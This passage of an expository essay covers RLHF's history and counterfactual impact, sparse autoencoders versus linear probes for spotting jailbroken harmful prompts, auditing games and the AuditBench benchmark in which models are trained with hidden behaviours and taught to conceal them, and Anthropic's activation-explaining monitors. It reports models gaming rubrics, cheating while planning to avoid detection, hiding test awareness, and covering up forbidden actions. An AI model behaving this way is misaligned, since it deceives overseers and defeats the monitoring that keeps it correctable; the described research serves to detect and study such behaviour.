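That last figure is the closest the study comes to an ablation of the human comparisons. On the Bradley–Terry scale, InstructGPT's 85% win rate against plain GPT-3 is a lead of 1.7 points, and its 73% win rate against the supervised model is a lead of 1.0, so somewhat more than half of the gain over plain GPT-3 seems to have come after the supervised step. The split is rough because the win rates don't fit a single scale very well. The contractors rated the supervised model above GPT-3 with worked examples, yet InstructGPT beat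 the supervised model slightly more often than it beat GPT-3 with worked examples.

The results on harm were less impressive. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was no less biased than GPT-3, and it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs only when told to be respectful. Without that instruction it produced no fewer, and when told to be toxic it produced far more. Ouyang and colleagues suggest its greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm. They had told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, though not when judging the final model.

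So InstructGPT was clearly better aligned, in the sense of doing what its users intended. Whether it was safer depended on the users.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why better data would not fix everything. The reward model learns what people approve of, and people approve of some things that are bad. In one experiment they cite, a simulated robot hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of grasping it, because the two looked the same on screen. In another, people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors. Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental limitation, meaning that any full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. They also say that although RLHF seems to improve average behaviour, its effect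 on worst-case behaviour is unclear. (Whether it changes a model deeply or only on the surface is also in dispute.)

### What has replaced it

By 2026, human comparisons are one of several sources of reward. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes one early change, direct preference optimisation, a 2023 method that drops the separate reward model and builds the Bradley–Terry formula into the language model's own loss. *RubricHub* (2026) describes two later sources of reward. In tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers can reward correct answers because a computer can check them. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria.

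Another language model usually grades answers against the rubric, so the training signal depends heavily on the grader's quality, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a trade-off between reward models trained on preferences, which work for almost any task but can be opaque, and checkable rewards, which are reliable but need tasks with checkable outcomes. Models can also game rubrics, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites work on this problem.

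RLHF deserves only part of the credit for this. Checkable rewards are closer to what reinforcement learning used before 2017, when the score in an Atari game was the usual reward. RLHF contributed more to rubric training, because both turn judgements about open-ended answers into a reward.

### Christiano's case for the work

Paul Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper, contributed to the InstructGPT paper, and for a time led the OpenAI team that applied RLHF to language models. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends his decision to work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020.

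He never expected simple RLHF to be enough. People can't always judge the consequences of an action, and a model might behave well until it can do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. But he thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, evaluate what it does and train it to do what they rate highly. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical because human judgements cost too much. As long as they believed that, they had little interest in the approach's deeper problems.

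He argues first that fields usually make progress by solving real problems one at a time. It is hard to interest people in a speculative failure of RLHF if nobody has built RLHF, and harder if ordinary models already misbehave in ways RLHF would fix.

Christiano also argues that a working system makes failures observable. People could predict in 2016 that a model trained for approval would learn to mislead its judges, but they learn more by training one and observing it. Several more ambitious proposals also need the same parts, including a way to learn a reward from an expensive judge. One is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person can judge a question that would otherwise be too hard. Another is recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. Christiano also thinks that practice in turning theory into working systems will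 help with later alignment methods, even very different ones.

These arguments support some early work on RLHF, but they don't imply that every improvement to it is valuable. Christiano says so himself, and rejects what he calls "a vague association" between RLHF progress and alignment progress. He thinks that someone who wants to count a piece of research as alignment work should be able to argue that it helps with an important failure. He gives four examples of work that he is particularly excited about:

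- Making models robust where developers can't train on the situations that matter, or where even very rare failures matter. For example, a failure that happens once in ten million cases will probably never appear in a dataset of 100,000.
- Getting more correct answers in areas where people can't easily judge them and nothing else provides feedback.
- Fixing clear cases in which a model knows something and doesn't say it, or knows what people want and does something else.
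- Creating small, contained versions of the failures that could eventually be catastrophic, so that researchers can study them.

The invented laboratory's work on deception would fit the third example, since its staff had independent evidence that the model knew the truth. A project that only made a chatbot's answers more pleasant would not obviously fit any of the examples, even if it used the same algorithm and produced a larger gain in human ratings.

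### Three objections

Critics say that RLHF brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano replied in early 2023 that RLHF had hardly affected companies' revenue so far, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that someone else would have developed it.

He also doubts that it is wise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want, and compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will hate taxes more. If people underestimate what models can do, progress may be slower for a while and then more sudden. He expects most of the useful safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, and would rather not rush through that period. This last argument is weaker for someone who expects extra years of safety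 research to be equally useful whenever they come.

The second objection is that RLHF hides problems, because it trains away behavior that looks bad to the judges and leaves bad behavior that looks fine to them. Christiano grants that this can happen, but points out that researchers can still train models without RLHF. They can also train a model with weak judges and have stronger ones check the result, which is a good way to produce realistic failures for study. On the worry that RLHF creates a false sense of security, he thinks developers without it would have covered up the same problems with cruder fixes.

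His reply works well for researchers, who can choose to train such a model, but less well for outsiders, who usually see only the finished product. It also doesn't show that companies will look for problems that no longer embarrass them.

Some critics argue that work on RLHF is a distraction that makes a dead end look promising, because learning from human judgements can't be made to work on very capable systems. Christiano says this would be a powerful argument if it were true, because most of the benefits he claims would not be real. But he thinks the known difficulties mostly begin somewhere above human-level ability, and nobody knows how far above. He also considers it an open question whether models will learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures, and thinks the existing arguments could justify a probability of 50%, but not 90%.

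### ChatGPT and the $10 billion

OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two months before Christiano's post. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, replied there that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He thought RLHF deserved most of the credit for this.

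Besides using RLHF, ChatGPT was based on a newer model, GPT-3.5. Christiano thought it succeeded largely because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use. In his view, people had not noticed how good language models had become, and would have found out soon anyway. He expected that training on good example dialogues instead would have had a very similar effect.

As evidence, he compared two other OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. They shared a base model, but only the second had been trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model, and he had seen only modest differences between them. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show what happens without human feedback because, as a commenter explained, OpenAI had trained the first model to imitate outputs that human reviewers rated highly. It therefore compares two ways of using human ratings,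 both of which some people call RLHF.

The InstructGPT results are some evidence against Christiano's claim, since a model that lost 73% of comparisons was arguably not "nearly as good". But a win rate measures how often people prefer an answer, not how much. Customers might not pay much more for a model that is usually slightly better.

A few weeks later, Habryka pointed to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had behaved so badly in public that he called it economically unviable. Another writer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, RLHF might matter commercially because it prevents embarrassing answers, even if it does little for typical ones. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Sydney also searched the web, which gave users another way to manipulate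 it, so its behavior is weak evidence for or against RLHF's commercial importance.

Christiano also argued that if ChatGPT gets credit for $10 billion, then GPT-3, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the invention of the underlying network design should get credit for large sums too. He thought these claims would add up to far more than the total variation in AI investment.

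There are two answers to this. One commenter pointed out that counterfactual impacts often add up to more than the total. If a company needed both of its founders, each founder's counterfactual impact is the entire company, so together they get credit for two companies. (Shapley values would give each founder half.) The other answer came from Christiano himself. When causes are independent, their variances add up, but their sizes don't. Suppose AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion. In billions, a hundred independent causes that each move it up or down by 10 give a total spread of

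$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$$

The individual effects sum to 1,000, but the total varies by only 100. So an effect of $10 billion is quite possible. The arithmetic rules out only much larger or much more numerous claims.

The two then found that their estimates were closer than their tone had suggested. Habryka had estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which would make $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably agree with that. (Another commenter thought the major companies would spend closer to $50 billion, which would make it 20%.) Converting this into time, Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money would go more directly towards building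 such a system.

Christiano's better-known estimate of "a few days" is of something different, the speedup from his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020. He also guessed that this work sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that time. The two figures are consistent, since three tenths of a percent of four years is about four days. He calls them wild guesses, and Habryka's estimates are no firmer.

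### Who else would have done it, and when

The counterfactual impact of a piece of work *w* on some outcome *V*, such as the amount of harm avoided, is

$$\text{impact}(w) = \mathbb{E}[V \mid w] - \mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{no } w]$$

The second term has to include whatever other people would have done instead. Suppose a method does *b*(*t*) of good per year once developers adopt it. With the work, they adopt it at time $t_1$, and without the work, someone else's version arrives at $t_2$. Then

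$$\text{value of the method} = \int_{t_1}^{\infty} b(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{value of bringing it forward} = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} b(t)\,dt$$

If a method prevents 100 serious incidents a year for ten years, it prevents 1,000 in total. If a rival would have published it six months later, its developers prevented only 50 of those. But if there was a one-in-ten chance that nobody else would ever have developed it, their expected impact is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 50, or 145 incidents. More than two thirds of that comes from the one-in-ten case, so a small disagreement about whether anyone else would have developed the method can matter more than a large one about how well it works.

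Christiano thought somebody was definitely going to do RLHF sooner or later. The 2017 paper supports him to some extent, since it cites a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings and says others had already considered the basic approach. Companies also had an obvious motive once InstructGPT existed. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post from that time, says even people who cared only about capabilities should be interested, because a model had done as well as one with about a hundred times as many parameters.

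Habryka replied that Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, was the only other leading laboratory to set up its own RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, as someone who would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent example, because he thought Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if people had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI.

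By mid-2023, according to Casper and colleagues, RLHF was a key part of training Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat, as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. So other companies could adopt it quickly once they wanted to. But they had already seen ChatGPT succeed, so we can't tell from this when they would have started using RLHF without that example.

If others would have developed RLHF a month later, the early researchers barely sped up AI, but they also barely helped alignment. According to Habryka, people who defended RLHF in earlier arguments with him did not argue that they were replaceable. They said the work might well not happen without them, and the main disagreement was over whether RLHF would remove an obstacle to commercial AI.

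Christiano thinks that RLHF was bound to happen and that it was worth doing early. These views are consistent. If companies were always going to adopt RLHF when it became profitable, doing the research years earlier would give alignment researchers a head start without making products arrive much sooner. He says that his team worked on it before it was a big deal commercially, and that the value of being early was getting started on the next thing.

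That makes the next thing important, and here Christiano concedes a good deal. Most of the follow-up work did not go very well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on models about a hundredth of the size that they turned out to need. If follow-up work needs both RLHF and sufficiently large models, it can begin only when the later of the two arrives:

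$$t_{\text{follow-up}} = \max(t_{\text{RLHF}},\; t_{\text{large models}})$$

If large enough models arrived in 2022, having RLHF in 2019 instead of 2021 would not have started this work any sooner. The early researchers would still have gained experience and built useful tools. But Christiano thinks the most compelling argument against the impact of his work is that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked better with small models.

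## Interpretability tools compared with simpler methods

Comparing an interpretability tool with a simpler method is easier than deciding how much credit RLHF deserves, because researchers can test both methods on the same task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) but mostly judged its progress without such comparisons. When it compared SAEs with simpler methods on a practical task, the simpler methods performed better.

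### How an SAE works

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, *x*. An SAE describes that list as a sum of a few directions drawn from a much larger stock:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

Each $f_j$ is the strength of one feature, and $d_j$ is that feature's direction. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, so a feature is either off or positive. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions to minimise

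$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active features})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the SAE for using many features at once, because otherwise it could reconstruct *x* from uninterpretable features.

The most ambitious hope was to list everything a model represents and check the list for anything dangerous. The list would have to be nearly complete, and its features would have to match the concepts the model uses. Nobody has a correct list of a model's concepts to check against, so researchers instead compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by their reconstruction error at a given number of active features.

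Google DeepMind now considers this a tactical mistake. Zero error would have been fantastic but was never realistic, and the team could not say what a somewhat smaller error would make possible. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the remaining error is large enough that replacing the activity at a single layer with a leading SAE's reconstruction usually makes the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Neel Nanda, a co-author of Google DeepMind's posts on SAEs, replied that nobody knew how to evaluate an SAE's quality, and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

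The sparsity measure has a loophole. If feature *j* is active on a share $p_j$ of tokens, the average number of active features is

$$\sum_j p_j$$

An SAE with 100,000 features, each active on 0.1% of tokens, averages 100 active features per token. So does one with 50,000 such features and another 100 that are active half the time. The second SAE is probably worse, because features that fire very often tend to look meaningless, but both get the same sparsity score. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this problem in two popular designs and largely fixed it by changing the penalty. They add that averaging interpretability grades across all features has a similar flaw. An SAE could score well by having a huge number of features for particular pairs of words, even if a few opaque features represented everything else.

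### Spotting harmful requests

In 2025, the same researchers tried SAEs on a task that one can describe without mentioning interpretability. The task was to tell whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose, even if a jailbreak disguises it. Their baseline was a linear probe, which is about the simplest classifier there is. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, with weights *w* fitted to labelled examples:

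$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + v)$$

The SAE version works the same way but can use only a few of the SAE's features. The researchers expected this limit to help on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with only a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit coincidental patterns in the training data.

The researchers used Google's Gemma 2 9B and trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. The harmful prompts came from the HarmBench benchmark and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They added jailbreaks to some prompts and turned others into harmless requests that only looked harmful, such as counting the words in a dangerous question. The final test had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and types of harmful-looking but harmless requests that were not in the training data.

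The researchers report the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe did nearly perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

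The researchers suspected that their SAEs had seen too little chat, but training them further on conversations closed only about half the gap. They also fitted an ordinary linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of to *x*. On familiar kinds of prompt, it did almost as well as the original probe. On unfamiliar ones, its score was 0.04 to 0.05 lower, so it would rank about one pair in 20 incorrectly, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the original probe. The reconstruction had lost some of the information that the probe needed to detect new jailbreaks.

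SAEs did help with preparing the data. One of the SAE features that best distinguished the two training sets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed such cues before the comparison, which must have helped the linear probe too, so the results somewhat understate what the SAEs contributed. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods, such as looking at the texts to which a linear probe responds most strongly, found accidental cues and poor data about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAE probes do not consistently beat baselines even in difficult conditions, and that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

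Google DeepMind then cut back its work on SAEs. Smith and colleagues say their own experiment would not have justified this on its own. But other groups had found similarly poor results for steering and for making models forget dangerous knowledge. The few successes against proper baselines mostly involved simple targets, such as recognising a pattern used in programming. Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a task where they beat the baselines.

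They still recommend SAEs for exploring an unexplained failure or suggesting hypotheses. Researchers have used SAEs to find, for example, that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. Others have kept developing SAEs, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 include a new variant.

### What the probing result is evidence about

Commenting on the results, Marks, who works at Anthropic, argued that even if an SAE split a model's activity perfectly into concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. The failure would then be evidence against the idea that this restriction helps probes generalise, rather than against SAEs in particular. Marks would prefer a test in which a person reads the features and excludes the irrelevant ones, because that would make use of people's ability to interpret them.

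Another commenter pointed out that the probe learns "harmful intent" as the dataset makers defined it. The model's concept may be slightly different, and an SAE that captured it would do worse than the probe for that reason. One could test this by predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt.

The Google DeepMind researchers replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if probes can do this and SAEs can't. I think this settles which detector to use, but it is much weaker evidence about which tool better explains how a model thinks.

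Marks thinks a strong baseline that relies on interpreting the model's internals should shift credit from one interpretability method to another, while one that doesn't should convince people that interpretability as a whole is less needed than they thought. Marks puts a linear probe used purely as a classifier in the second group, because using it doesn't require understanding the direction it finds.

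Interpretability could have an advantage over simpler methods in discovering problems that nobody anticipated, but Marks attributes only about 35% of its expected value to this. Marks attributes most of the rest to known problems for which nobody can collect the right data. For example, a model might tell people what it believes, or what it expects them to believe. Both habits produce the same answer whenever people are right, so labelled examples cannot show which habit the model has. The invented laboratory avoids this difficulty on its 1,000 questions because it has independent evidence of the truth, but it would have no such labels for questions that its staff can't answer.

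One commenter doubted that this would come up much in practice if developers put as much effort into data as into interpretability. Marks's own demonstration is also less persuasive than it first was. It removed a classifier's reliance on gender without using data labelled by gender, but simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, but maintains that the argument still holds for harder cases.

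Some tools that use a model's internals are simpler than SAEs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used a model's own neurons, which need no extra training or labels. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

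### The simplest method first

In December 2025, Google DeepMind turned these lessons into a procedure it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers pick a long-range goal and a proxy task, then try the simplest methods on the task, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, steering it or fitting a probe. They design a new method only if these fail. The team's main example is work on steering Sonnet 4.5, where using SAE features worked no better than using a single pair of sentences.

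Curiosity-driven projects get a fixed period of exploration, ideally about two weeks. Researchers then look for a proxy task to test what they think they have learned, and move on if they can't find one.

Google DeepMind leaves room for attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks, but calls this one bet among several and wants to judge it by its results on tasks. Its reasons for pessimism include the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and similar methods, which shows no sign of going away. Networks also partly repair themselves when a researcher disables a component, which makes the results of the experiment harder to interpret. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the next two to five in case very powerful AI arrives soon.

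One critic objected in 2026 that this procedure would crowd out understanding. A method can improve a metric without teaching anyone how the model works, and a method that reveals something true about the model may not beat a simple baseline. Interpretability also has drawbacks that black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, do not. If the metric decides which projects continue, only those that beat the simple baselines will survive. Researchers would then be slower than people who pursue the metric directly, yet not free to do basic science. The critic thinks they should commit to either improving the metric or doing basic science.

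Google DeepMind's partial answer is that a proxy task can test understanding. Someone who claims to know why a model deceives should be able to predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception. Shone and Dunlap report a result of this sort, finding that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A test of the model's answers alone could have counted those methods as successes.

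The objection is stronger about timing. Simple methods do well today partly because models write down so much of their reasoning. If models stop doing so, a tool that performs worse than simple methods now could become the best one available, but perhaps nobody will have developed it. A participant in the exchange with Marks similarly said that black-box methods can often explain a model's behaviour today but may not always be able to. Researchers using the pragmatic procedure can allow for this by choosing proxy tasks on which simple methods ought to struggle, such as finding something that a model has learned to conceal.

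### The hidden-objective game

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a secret flaw and another tries to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of the reward models used in RLHF, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases.

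The model exploited the remaining biases too, so it seemed to have learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly, not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

Four teams had three days to investigate a model without being told its objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), searches of the training data, and attacks on the model's behaviour. In one attack, an investigator has the model write the user's side of a conversation, which may include information that the model has learned to leave out of its replies as the assistant.

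The game shows that an audit can succeed, but not how much the SAEs contributed. The three winning teams had both the weights and the data, so either could explain their success. Marks later said that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording, was a good baseline in this game. Marks took that mainly as evidence that people can understand training data without interpretability more easily than they had realised. The same people also can't play again once they know the answer, which makes it hard to compare tools.

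### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. They built 56 models for it to investigate, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and passing off hard-coded test answers as real solutions to impossible programming problems.

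Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model to hide it. They planted it with either 3,000 example conversations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. They taught concealment either by training the model to imitate answers without confessions or by using a stronger method that also penalised confessions. They report that before concealment training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The stronger method lowered these rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

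The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It can always chat with its target, and in most investigations it also gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it names ten candidate behaviours, and it succeeds if another model judges that any of them matches the real one. It used each tool in 896 investigations, 16 for each target.

| What the agent could use besides chat | Success rate |
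|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion (the target continues raw text, with no chat format), with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling (the target writes the user's messages), with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (the target's answer must start with chosen words), with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of audits by Petri | 30.9% |
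| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first three tools were no better than plain chat when the agent had to write its own prompts, but they became the best in the study when a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Much of a tool's value therefore depended on how the researchers had set it up for the agent.

The 58% success rate for text completion also depends heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviours. On the models trained on documents, the rate was 86.6% with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% with the stronger. The overall average of 58% therefore implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own flaw will presumably produce similar documents when asked to continue a text, but a model that developed a flaw in some other way might not.

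White-box tools, which inspect or alter a model's internals, gave mixed results. With the weaker concealment training, they raised the agent's average success rate on document-trained models from 40.2% to 46.9% but made almost no difference on conversation-trained ones. With the stronger concealment training, they made the agent slightly worse on both. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. The better white-box tools were activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, and a kind of steering.

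SAEs did help in some cases. One target was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features, because features about regulation and criticism of government systems suggested what to ask. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with text completion or prefilling and a helper. This target was also one of the 12 models on which the researchers had tuned their tools, so these results may overstate how well all the tools work. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. When the target had only the weaker concealment training, the agent almost always found this favouritism with user sampling and a helper.

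### When a good tool doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They ran it on fixed prompts and gave all the output to a model, which made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In a second test, a judge given the hidden behaviour counted the outputs that were strong evidence of it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent, and the researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

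One reason is that the agent didn't use the tools much, or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs where it could use text completion without a helper, it never did. When it could choose how the target's answer began, it often chose words the target would probably have said anyway.

Tools can also distract the agent. Petri's standard scenarios mostly offer opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with most of the 14 behaviours. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of these runs it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Petri helped the agent notice when a model deferred to users who were wrong, raising detection from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. But the agent found concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. Steering towards honesty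 did more damage, because it often made models confess to faults they didn't have.

Good evidence doesn't help if the agent can't work out what it means. For the model that hard-coded test answers, the SAE produced a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. A judge who knows the answer can much more easily recognise that such a feature is relevant. A tool's score in isolation can therefore mislead, as an SAE's reconstruction error can, and both are easier to measure than whether the tool helped anyone learn something.

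Part of the gap may be due to Haiku 4.5 rather than the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap could narrow with more capable agents, and say that more work on presenting the tools' output would probably improve the results.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

All of these results come from models with deliberately planted flaws, which may be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. A tendency that emerged gradually from many kinds of training might be more diffuse. The benchmark could therefore favour white-box tools, just as planting behaviours with documents favours text completion. This makes it hard to say which tools would do best on a natural flaw.

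Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with weaker concealment training, but only 22.2% on the hardest targets, conversation-trained models with stronger concealment training. On these models, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A laboratory that tested its tools only on the easiest type of model could become badly overconfident, because nobody knows which type most resembles a future system that conceals something.

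The models also kept any quirks Llama already had, so the agent could find a real problem and still fail because it wasn't the planted one. The main results use only one base model.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team also announced that over the past year it had shifted towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact, but a complete account has proved difficult. The team still does some basic science on how models think and generalise.

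Google DeepMind had changed course largely because it was disappointed with its interpretability tools. Lindsey gives more weight to a growing need for such tools. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, reading what a model writes will become a weaker baseline, and tools that examine its internals will be more valuable even if they don't improve.

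The team also gets work from incidents in which Claude and other models have attacked real people and computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking when it acted and what in the situation prompted the action, but the model's written account may not show either.

The approach that Anthropic finds most tractable is to translate internal activity into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn the activity *x* into a written description, and the other tries to recover *x* from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a small error:

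$$\|x - \text{reconstruct}(\text{describe}(x))\|^2$$

This is the same reconstruction error as an SAE's, but with a passage of text in place of the list of features. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On an automated auditing benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than baselines and could succeed without the model's training data. This result is better than those of most white-box tools on AuditBench, although it comes from one misaligned model rather than 56.

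Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes two more practical uses. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the tool showed that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. It also helped researchers find the training data that had caused an early version of Opus 4.6 to answer some English questions in other languages.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One weakness is that training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can recover *x*, whether or not they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the first copy could draw its own inferences and describe something that isn't in the activity, so they checked their audit findings with independent methods.

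When misbehaviour is rare, even a fairly accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million involve serious misbehaviour, and that a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 10,000 alarms, of which 90 would be real. If the company shut down every flagged conversation, it would be wrong more than 99% of the time, so it would need a second check to sort the alarms. It would still miss the ten serious cases that the monitor didn't flag.

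## Why vision-model interpretability may carry less safety weight

Anthropic's monitors examine language models, but much of the research style behind them began with image classifiers. Work on image models arguably counts for less as safety progress than behavioural fine-tuning does. This argument draws on remarks that several researchers made for different purposes, and some of those researchers would reject the conclusion, so the ranking is not an agreed one.

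### How a network recognises a car

An image classifier turns the pixels of a picture into a score for each label on a fixed list. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories from the ImageNet dataset. To learn what a neuron responds to, they collected the photographs that activate it most strongly. They also used feature visualisation, which adjusts an artificial image step by step until it activates the neuron as much as possible. Then they examined the weights connecting the neuron to earlier ones. They call a set of features and the connections between them a circuit.

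One neuron, a little past the middle of the network, detects cars. It looks for windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. A toy version, with invented weights, is

$$\text{car} = \text{ReLU}(\text{windows}_{\text{top}} + \text{wheels}_{\text{bottom}} - \text{windows}_{\text{bottom}} - \text{wheels}_{\text{top}} - 1)$$

where each input is 1 if the feature is there and 0 if it isn't. Windows above wheels give 1. Windows alone give 0. An upside-down car also gives 0, because its sum is −3.

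One layer has a pure car neuron, but the next spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and think it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together. But someone who inspected one of these neurons and labelled it "dog" would miss that it also responds to cars. Superposition also makes weights hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 different connections.

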